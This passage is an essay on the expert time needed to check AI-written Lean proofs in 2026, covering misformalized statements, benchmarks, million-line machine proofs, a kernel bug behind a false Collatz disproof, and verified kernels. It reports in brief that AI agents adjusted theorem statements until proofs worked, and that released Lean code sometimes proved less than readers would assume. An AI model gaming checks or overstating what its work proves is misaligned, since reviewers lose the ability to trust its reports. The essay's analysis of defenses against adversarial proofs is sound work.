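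A simpler system found more errors in October 2026. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose model a set of Lean tools and let it work on each problem until it succeeded or ran out of budget. Of 236 statements that the repository listed as open, it settled eight, two of them only after the team repaired the statements. One of the two, a conjecture about graphs, used the wrong graph to compute a quantity. The team lists at least ten targets with faulty statements, more than the system settled.

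The best-known of these is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is roughly that a smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere must be an ordinary sphere. The Lean statement omitted the requirement that the space be Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighborhoods that do not overlap. A line with two copies of zero, for example, is not Hausdorff, because every neighborhood of one zero overlaps every neighborhood of the other. Mathematicians usually include the requirement in the definition of a manifold, so they would not think to state it separately. Without it, the statement also covered spaces that have the right overall shape but are not spheres, and h1 found a short disproof. The intended conjecture was still open at the time.

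Provers miss some errors, however. Firsching and colleagues ran AlphaProof on the 100 statements they had audited. It disproved none of them in any run, although four were unprovable. Provers are also unlikely to catch a formal statement that differs from the original but is just as hard.

As provers improve, an easy proof will become weaker evidence of a mistake in the formal statement. Bloom had selected Erdős problem 74 as one of the most difficult and interesting open problems, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved it in all six of its attempts. The cheapest attempt took five hours and cost $47. Experts who reread a statement only when its proof looked suspiciously easy would misjudge more and more often which statements to reread, so they need to reread the statement behind every proof they intend to rely on.

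### When the proof costs less than the reading

The repository also serves as a benchmark. On the 100 audited statements, Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools proved 68 and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66, while AlphaProof alone proved about 49. Moalla and colleagues later reached 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The maximum score is 96 because four of the statements are unprovable.

At first, no system solved any of the 100 open problems in a companion set. Of the 17 problems whose status has since changed, 13 now have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three turned out to have been solved already in the literature. An expert who confirms that a statement is faithful therefore still has to check whether the result is new.

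For easier open problems, checking the statement can take more work than proving it. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate 492 OEIS conjectures into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, their system had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures, and people reviewed all 44 statements and judged them correct.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, at an average of about $10 each. Claude Fable 5, with a larger budget, resolved 44 of a random subset of 100. Adamczewski used the statements without checking them further, and thinks some are probably misformalized. When he reran the Opus solutions through comparator, the stricter checker from the first section, it rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had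 an unusual defect. It also accepted two that the first checker had lacked the resources to finish, which brought the final count to 144.

Unreviewed statements are acceptable for comparing models, since the errors probably help all of them about equally. Anyone who wants to use one of the theorems still has to read its statement. If a specialist's time costs $100 an hour, half an hour of reading costs $50, five times as much as the average proof.

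FrontierMath Erdős, at the other extreme, has 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom selected the best version where the repository had several. An AI system translated the other 18, and he reviewed each one. At half an hour per statement, reading all 68 would take about 34 hours. But Bloom had an advantage over most reviewers because he had already worked out the most sensible version of many ambiguous problems for his website. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this work as crucial.

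With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a resolution costs about $10,000, including failed attempts. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. It disproved one of these, problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

Astra's two successful benchmark attempts cost $218 and $247, more than 20 times the average for Opus's solutions in OEIS Open. Even a hard conjecture can have a short statement, though. Problem 1 takes one sentence: if all subsets of a set of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *N* have different sums, then *N* must be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ. This supports the claim that the cost of expert checking does not rise with the difficulty of the proof, at least for problems stated in elementary terms.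 The benchmark was limited to such problems because each conjecture had to use definitions from Mathlib or short additional ones.

### Statements fixed in advance

An author who writes both a statement and its proof can change the statement until the proof works, as the agents in the MIP\* = RE project repeatedly did. Using a statement that someone else has already written and reviewed prevents this. It also lets experts read the statement before anyone announces a result. According to Firsching and colleagues, the Formal Conjectures repository has served this purpose for three major results of 2026.

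In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Claude Fable. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. Alpöge also announced a positive answer to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way to describe it locally with complex numbers. Formal proofs of statements already in the repository confirmed both results.

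OpenAI also used the repository's statement for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force. It changed only the imports, labels, namespace and notation. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem lists four alternatives, and the proof establishes the two that allow a force. The formal statement makes this restriction explicit, so a reader can see exactly what OpenAI proved without following the argument.

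A statement written in advance can still be wrong. Before any prover attempted them, the repository's statement of problem 124 had an extra hypothesis and its statement of the Poincaré conjecture was missing one. Rute also noted that many of the repository's files import definitions from outside Mathlib, so they were not ideal targets for comparator. He wanted files that depend only on Mathlib, so that outsiders would know exactly what they had to prove.

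Famous conjectures are also the easiest results to prepare for, because many people know the intended statement and care whether the formal version is right. In the same discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow contrasted them with an ordinary lemma in a preprint, where the author usually supplies both the theorem and its Lean version. He thought the average referee would find it very hard to make sure the two match, even with a cooperative author, and suggested setting that problem aside for now.

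## The machine-written proofs of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs of some of the longest and most famous theorems in mathematics. These proofs run to millions of lines, and nobody is likely to read one in full, so they are a good test of whether longer proofs need more expert checking. Some of the theorem statements fit on a line or two, while others rest on thousands of lines of definitions.

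### One day to accept the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For some complex numbers *s*, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends it to every other *s* except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called its trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

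On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that the release consisted of 17 million lines of uncommented Lean, with no paper. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which had run past 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

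The statement was already in Mathlib, where it takes up two lines. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it has none in ordinary mathematics. The condition *s* ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

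The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published on Xena nine days earlier, which asked whether the formal statement is faithful to the original, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Experts in Lean and number theory had confirmed that the formal statement was faithful when they vetted Mathlib's definition, before the proof existed. To check that the code proves this statement, volunteers put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

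Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, he had compiled all 175,187 files without errors. By 19:05, an independently written kernel had accepted the whole proof after running for 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a similar set of checks and reported the same result on November 21 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

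Both mathematicians ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had helped find the proof. The results came from ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, so this is not the serious weakness it would have been if Claude had judged the proof. Both mathematicians also published enough for other people to repeat the work.

The length of the proof did take up some of people's time. Older versions of two checkers could not process it because they did not support one of its data types. Another checker reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Someone had to work out that none of these was a rejection. Dozens of people also compiled the code. If fifty of them each spent an eight-hour day on it, which is only a guess, the total was 400 hours. Reading 250,000 pages at ten minutes a page would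 take about 42,000 hours, or 21 working years. Most of the 400 hours would have been duplicated work, which volunteers are unlikely to do for a less famous theorem.

According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Ravi Vakil posted a second proof of the hypothesis that day, a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Someone who knows the subject has to study the argument to find out whether such problems are fatal. Alpöge's proof was easier to accept, even though it is about 17 million lines long.

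Experts had more to read for the rest of Alpöge's release, which covers Dirichlet *L*-functions. These resemble the zeta function but multiply each term of the sum by a number from a repeating pattern. The release contains its own statements of the hypothesis for these functions. Nobody had vetted those statements in advance, but they are short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* locates the entire claim in two of the 175,187 files, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines clause by clause.

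The general statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0 and less than 1, a detail that is easy to miss. If the pattern keeps the odd terms and drops the even ones, the resulting function is (1 − 2⁻ˢ) times the zeta function. It is therefore zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which holds for infinitely many complex numbers with real part exactly 0. With "at least 0" in place of "greater than 0", the statement would have been false and no valid proof could exist.

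A skeptic who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function has another way to check the result. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the sum of a whole number's divisors. For every *n* above 5,040, the sum is less than

*e*^γ × *n* × log log *n*

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. For *n* = 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,880. A reader can understand this statement without knowing anything about complex numbers.

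### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. According to Rubinstein, one edition of the proof has about 76,000 lines and a more readable one has about 300,000. The theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's.

This is close to a controlled experiment on proof length. The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200, which made it easier for a machine to check but did not change how much an expert has to read. Rubinstein ran comparator, the tool that matches a proof to a separately written statement, in its strictest mode on the 76,000-line edition, and all six kernels accepted the proof within five hours. Lean's own kernels were still checking the original's exported proof two days after the release, though they had already accepted every file individually.

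Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from August, is also a very long proof of a short statement. Claude agents wrote the statements of all 29,511 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, the agents usually checked one another's statements for truth before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A reader deciding whether to accept the final theorem can ignore the intermediate ones, since a mistake in any of their statements could only have wasted some of the run's six billion output tokens.

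The main practical obstacle was compiling the code, for which Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof is longer but easier to recheck, because Sutherland published it in an exported form that others can verify without compiling anything. He estimates that checking it takes about 100 gigabytes of memory with comparator and about 50 with con-leche. Large universities have machines that size, unlike most individual mathematicians.

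### Statements that take weeks to read

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which cannot be broken down further. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families known as groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

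In October 2026 the company announced a formal proof. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents had written 43.1 million lines of Lean. They also found 34 noteworthy problems in the published literature. The most substantial concerned an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the different route they took to avoid this problem.

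The formal statement is five lines long, but it has to name every group on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate project that has formalized parts of the classification, had the same problem and concluded that such a list could not be expressed in Mathlib's current vocabulary, however carefully it was written. The definitions in Axiom's statement come from Tau Ceti, a library written entirely by AI. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. When Buzzard wrote the post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

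The Hodge conjecture requires even more reading. It is roughly the claim that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. In November 2026, a proposed statement of the conjecture for the Formal Conjectures repository, without any proof, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

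The table applies the cost model from the first section to these cases. It assumes that an expert reads one line a minute, a rate nobody has measured, and it leaves out the shared cost *F*.

| Result | Lines of proof | Lines an expert must read | Hours at one minute per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | About 5 | 0.1 |
| Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems | 17 million | About 20 | 0.3 |
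| The same five theorems, shortened | 76,000 | About 20 | 0.3 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 | 93 |
| Hodge conjecture, statement only | None | Over 10,000 | Over 167 |

The reading time depends mostly on the definitions and hardly on the proof. The classification's proof is about three times as long as Fermat's, but its statement takes about a thousand times as long to read. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, which has no proof, takes the longest to read. A slower or faster reader would change every entry in the last column by the same factor, so the comparison would stay the same.

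Difficulty does not explain the pattern either. The Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture are both Millennium Prize problems, but Mathlib has the definitions needed to state only the first. Buzzard attributes such long statements to gaps in the current libraries, so the Hodge conjecture should become quicker to check as reviewers add its definitions to Mathlib. The hours spent checking those definitions would then count toward the shared cost *F* instead of *D*.

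Published successes probably make theorem statements look shorter than they usually are. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark, is meant for theorems that can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of new ones. Other benchmarks have similar limits, so they rarely include theorems that need thousands of lines of new definitions.

Reading the 5,600 lines relevant to the classification would take 93 hours, a little over two working weeks. At ten minutes a page, reading the original 15,000 pages once would take 2,500 hours, and checking them would take far longer. The shorter time is possible because someone separated the relevant lines from the other imports. Reading all 250,000 lines would take about 4,200 hours.

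### Short statements with long definitions

Chow, Liao and Qin (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, describe using 1.9 million lines of Lean to formalize a 1982 theorem about three-dimensional spaces with positive curvature. They expect AI to produce far more proofs than people can review line by line, and suggest that people concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements.

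Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) went much further in *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture*. Geometrization is the theorem that every closed, oriented three-dimensional space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. The Lean statement takes up about half a page, but it uses the project's own terms, such as `TorusDecomposition` and `HasThurstonAtlas`, whose definitions a reader would have to look up. Liao and colleagues do not report how long those definitions are or how many hours anyone spent reviewing them, so the theorem cannot go in the table.

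The statement is written so that readers have less to take on trust. It spells out that the cutting surfaces are smooth, do not meet one another and satisfy a further condition on loops. If it only asserted that a torus decomposition exists, readers would have to find out what the project means by that term. The added detail makes the statement longer, but a mistake inside the definition would do less damage.

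A reader also has to decide whether the theorem is what mathematicians mean by geometrization. This version does not require the smallest possible set of cuts or claim that the cuts are unique. Liao and colleagues explain both choices and write that their automated checks "complement, rather than replace" mathematical review of the definitions.

Authors can sometimes choose much shorter definitions. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard predicted in 2024 that the sporadic groups would be easy to define, because each has a short presentation. A presentation is a list of basic moves and the rules they obey. For example, take two moves *a* and *b* with the rules

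*a*² = *b*³ = (*ab*)⁵ = 1

These define a group with 60 members. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) uses presentations to define most of the six sporadic groups that do not come from the largest one, the Monster. It defines the Monster in a similar way and builds several other sporadic groups from it.

A presentation is quick to read but hard to check. If a typo changed the 5 above to a 7, the group would become infinite, but the line would still look right. An expert would have to compare every symbol with a published table or prove something about the group, which Buzzard expected to be much harder than defining it. In the cost model, *D* would fall but the time per line, *r*, would rise, so counting lines understates the time needed to check very compressed definitions.

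### What a proof reveals about its definitions

Nobody seems to have read all the definitions in the classification's statement. Buzzard writes that the strongest evidence for the definitions being right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

If a typo made the definition of the Monster describe some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The formal theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would never accept a proof of it. The same applies to all 26 sporadic groups. If the infinite families are right and each of the 26 definitions describes a single group, an accepted proof means that none of the 26 groups is wrong, because every real sporadic group must be on the list. Two groups could have swapped names, but the list would still be complete.

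The argument fails if a definition is too broad. If a mistake in the definition of one of the infinite families made it include every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. An error that large would probably have been noticed, since the agents would not have needed 43 million lines that follow the published proof. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. If a family accidentally included the Monster, for example, the agents could have proved the theorem even with a wrong definition of the Monster.

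Proving more about the groups can rule out some of these errors. For one part of the classification, *FormaTheoria* proves that a finite simple group has a certain property if and only if it is on a certain list. This equivalence would be false if the list included a simple group without the property. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups from codes, lattices and other structures, and proves their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's versions are the same groups, experts would have much less reason to read those definitions line by line. The other 11, including the Monster, would still need a separate check.

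The strength of Buzzard's evidence also depends on how likely a proof was beforehand. Because of the selection effect described in the first section, a proof is better evidence when an AI system could probably have proved the faithful statement. This was true of the classification, which already had a published proof for the agents to follow. But the Hodge conjecture is open, so if an AI system suddenly proved the current formal statement, an expert should suspect the 10,000 lines of definitions before believing the result. For open conjectures with deep definitions, a proof is weakest as evidence, and the definitions take the most work to read.

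The Tau Ceti library is an attempt to lower the cost of expert checking. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, are incubating it. People write and review its roadmaps, which set out what to formalize. AI agents write all of the code and review each other's contributions, with instructions to look for misformalizations and vacuous statements. The project's description calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy", and its developers are working on tools for auditing long chains of them quickly.

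In the meantime, they expect trust in a definition to come from its use. As agents prove more theorems about a definition, a mistake in it becomes more likely to cause a visible failure. This works best when people already know the correct answer, for example, that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. It works less well if an agent can adjust each new theorem to fit a faulty definition, as agents sometimes did with lemmas in the MIP\* = RE project.

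### OpenAI's 722 papers

Many people were willing to check each of the theorems discussed so far. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result.

Buzzard says in his Xena post that around 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but he later refers to 290, which is 40 percent. By his count, the Lean code for around 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it, which is about one in eight whether the total is 290 or 325. Quanta Magazine reports 377 results for the whole release, a figure Torres repeats, but it may be counting something other than papers.

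One of the 38 is presented as a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture itself, though Buzzard calls that already an impressive achievement. OpenAI keeps the corollary's statement in a folder of challenge files for comparator, so a successful run would confirm only that the code proves the corollary. Someone has to compare the challenge file with the paper to notice the difference.

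OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. But a reader who sees a paper next to a folder of verified Lean code could easily assume that the code proves all the paper's main theorems.

OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. Three retractions among some 430 papers is a rate of 0.7 percent, and at that rate about two of the 290 papers with Lean code would have failed. Finding no failures would not be surprising, especially since nobody had systematically tested those papers either. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people had not yet answered his four questions for many of them, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

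For a rough estimate of the time the Lean code could save, suppose that comparing a formal statement with its paper takes half an hour and ordinary refereeing takes 20 hours per paper. The 252 papers whose code covers the main theorem would take 126 hours, and the other 470, including the 38, would take 9,400 hours. Both reading times are assumptions, and statements with deep definitions would take longer than half an hour. But under any plausible figures, the papers without a relevant formal statement would account for nearly all of the work.

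The release also shows the limits of assuming a fixed checking time per result. Reading a paper takes only half an hour, yet more than a month after the release, experts had still not done this for many papers that came with Lean code. The Riemann hypothesis took a day because hundreds of thousands of people knew what it was and a few dozen of them owned or could borrow a large computer. An obscure result in algebra may have only a handful of qualified readers, who may be busy with other work.

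### Accepted before it is understood

*Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman on the site Proofs and Prompts, objects to treating OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of their release. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a skeptic. Lean can take the skeptic's role, but then no person benefits from taking it. His example is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to imagine a third point soon sees why there can't be one and learns something about circles.

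Mathematicians have always relied on authority to some extent. Very few mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups have read its 15,000 pages, and a proof-checking kernel that anyone can rerun is arguably a better authority than a hundred authors, most of whom checked only their own part. Friedman's complaint about speed is stronger for the papers without Lean code, because nobody had verified anything in them when OpenAI announced the results.

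Defenders of formal proof can also reply that checking correctness was the part of review that took the most work. Anthropic notes that evaluating a new result can take years. In the first year after a prize of 100,000 marks for Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs. If the rules had required proofs written in Lean, a computer could have rejected all of them without taking an hour of a mathematician's time. The referees who gave up on the proof of the Kepler conjecture were also exhausted by checking steps, not by deciding whether the result mattered.

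A referee also has to judge whether a theorem is new and important, which Lean cannot check. Three of the supposedly open problems in Formal Conjectures, for example, were already in the literature. These judgments depend mostly on the statement, so they take no longer for a long proof than for a short one, but a referee has to make them for every result. At half an hour per paper, they would take another 361 hours for all 722 OpenAI papers.

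Understanding a proof, by contrast, takes more work when the proof is longer or harder. Two days after the Riemann release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen others, none of which it proves outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Mathematicians can accept the theorem before doing that work, however, and can skip the work for results that nobody finds interesting.

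Many machine-written proofs may never be worth the effort. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, and he is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's code probably has little ongoing value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They also report that the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions that another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI's code, found this was more trouble than it was worth, and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

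## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and the cost of trusting the kernel

Anyone who accepts a proof without reading it relies on the kernel to reject invalid ones. In July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof appeared, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture was false. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it, but they and others then spent months making the kernel more trustworthy. In the formula from the first section, that work is part of *F*, the expert time that all results share.

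### How an invalid proof passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two kernels had different bugs. Lean's kernel omitted a check on certain data types defined in terms of other data types. Nanoda made that check but omitted an unrelated one. The old nanoda wrongly accepted the same part of Kumar's proof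 that Lean's kernel failed to check.

The flaw allowed a proof of `False`, from which anything follows, so it could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as it disproved it. Reading the statement could not have exposed the problem, because the trick worked with any statement. Lean's ordinary front end makes the missing check before anything reaches the kernel, so only code that bypassed the front end could exploit the flaw. An honest author would probably never have run into it.

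On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

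People were bound to examine a disproof of the Collatz conjecture closely. If someone had used the same flaw to prove a plausible lemma in an obscure field, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Other bugs came to light that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on July 22, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more. In September, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a bug in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run. Lean's editor marked a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as successful, although the kernel's logic was not at fault. Ilunga's team had found the bug while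 trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

### What each check still assumes

The Lean manual describes a series of checks, each protecting against more than the one before, but all of them leave something to trust. The trusted base is logicians' term for everything that must be right for a checked proof to be believed.

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds errors and gaps in the theorem's own proof | Imported files are complete and honest |
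| `#print axioms` | Finds gaps and extra assumptions in everything the theorem uses | Nobody has tampered with Lean's record of what the kernel accepted |
| Replay with lean4checker | Finds theorems that never went through the kernel | The stored files are well formed, and the project's code has not compromised the computer or changed what the statement means |
| Comparator with several kernels | Resists deliberate deception and bugs in some of the kernels | The challenge file is right, the sandbox holds, Lean's logic is sound, and the proof cannot fool every kernel |

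A compiled Lean project stores its finished proofs in files. The tool lean4checker reads these files and runs every proof through the kernel again. Lean lets programmers add a theorem to its records without passing it through the kernel, and the second run exposes this. The check is therefore useful, although, as Carneiro (2024) concedes in *Lean4Lean*, using the kernel to check itself may seem odd.

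A replay comes after the project's own code has run, and that code can do anything any other program can. Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that he put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox before compiling it because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Comparator, the tool from the first section that checks a proof against an expert's challenge file, includes the sandbox in its procedure and exports the finished proof as plain data for the kernels to check outside it. For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends a "paranoid" setting that uses several independently written kernels. Its examples of high-risk uses are proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI".

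None of this takes expert time for each proof once someone has set it up. For example, the public benchmark lean-eval automatically runs comparator on every submitted solution.

These rechecks cannot verify some proofs. Certain tactics run a calculation as compiled code, which can be much faster than having the kernel do it, and record the answer as an axiom. Lean4checker and comparator cannot confirm the answer because they have no access to Lean's compiler. `#print axioms` lists such axioms, so a cautious reader can insist on a proof without them.

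The summer's bugs show how much the last level depends on its kernels. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, because exploiting it required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz bug did affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Adding the outdated version of nanoda would not have helped, but the repaired version would have rejected the disproof.

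Checking a proof with several kernels protects better against accidental errors than against attackers. An accidental error gets through only if every kernel mishandles it, but an attacker can use a different flaw in each kernel, as long as one proof can exploit them all. If each kernel has a usable flaw in one week out of ten, and the flaws are independent, two kernels are both vulnerable in one week out of 100, and four are all vulnerable in one week out of 10,000.

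Those figures are invented, and real kernels are not fully independent. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, also had the Collatz bug because its handling of the relevant data types was copied from the official kernel. Carneiro reports that most of the bugs and oddities found while building lean4lean also exist in the official kernel. A close copy is useful for studying the original, but it is a weaker safeguard than a separately designed kernel.

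### Kernels with proofs of their own

Another defense is to prove that a kernel cannot accept a false theorem. Breitner began working toward such a proof on July 30, two days after the Collatz report. He was on leave before the birth of his first child (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

His first design justified each step as it checked a proof. It interpreted every type as a set and every term as a member of a set. Whenever it concluded that a term *e* had type *t*, it also had to prove, in a small separate system, that the set-theoretic meaning of *e* belonged to that of *t*. This interpretation makes `False` the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, so the checker could never accept one.

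After a few weeks this checker could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. His later kernel, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. It shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, an interpretation in which they all hold. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof in Lean under Breitner's "heavy supervision", according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

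This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz disproof without making the checker slower. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. Its acceptance of the whole library is also strong evidence, obtained without anyone rereading a proof, that none of the earlier kernel bugs had let a false theorem into Mathlib.

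con-leche's consistency proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives an idea of how strong this assumption is. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the claim that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino show that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in that set theory would be a major discovery, and software testing would be unlikely to find it.

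Relying on con-leche's proof is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But an honest proof attempt is unlikely to trigger such a bug, and anyone can recheck the proof with a kernel that shares no code with the official one.

Con-leche's proof also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that it needs to run, which is where Ilunga's bug was. To reduce the risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both have the same bug.

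Experts still have to check that the statement of the consistency theorem means what it should, as with any theorem, because no kernel, verified or not, can detect a statement that doesn't. Arthur Adjedj is writing simpler kernels partly to make their specifications easier to validate.

Lean has shipped with the checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean since October, and one command runs all of them on a project along with the official kernel. De Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to take a few more months. That work has already shown that hand-written arguments about Lean's logic can be wrong. Carneiro had published a proof that every term has essentially one type, and later found an error in one of its lemmas. The 2024 paper lists the claim as a conjecture, although the argument for Lean's soundness does not need it.

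### Paulson's objection

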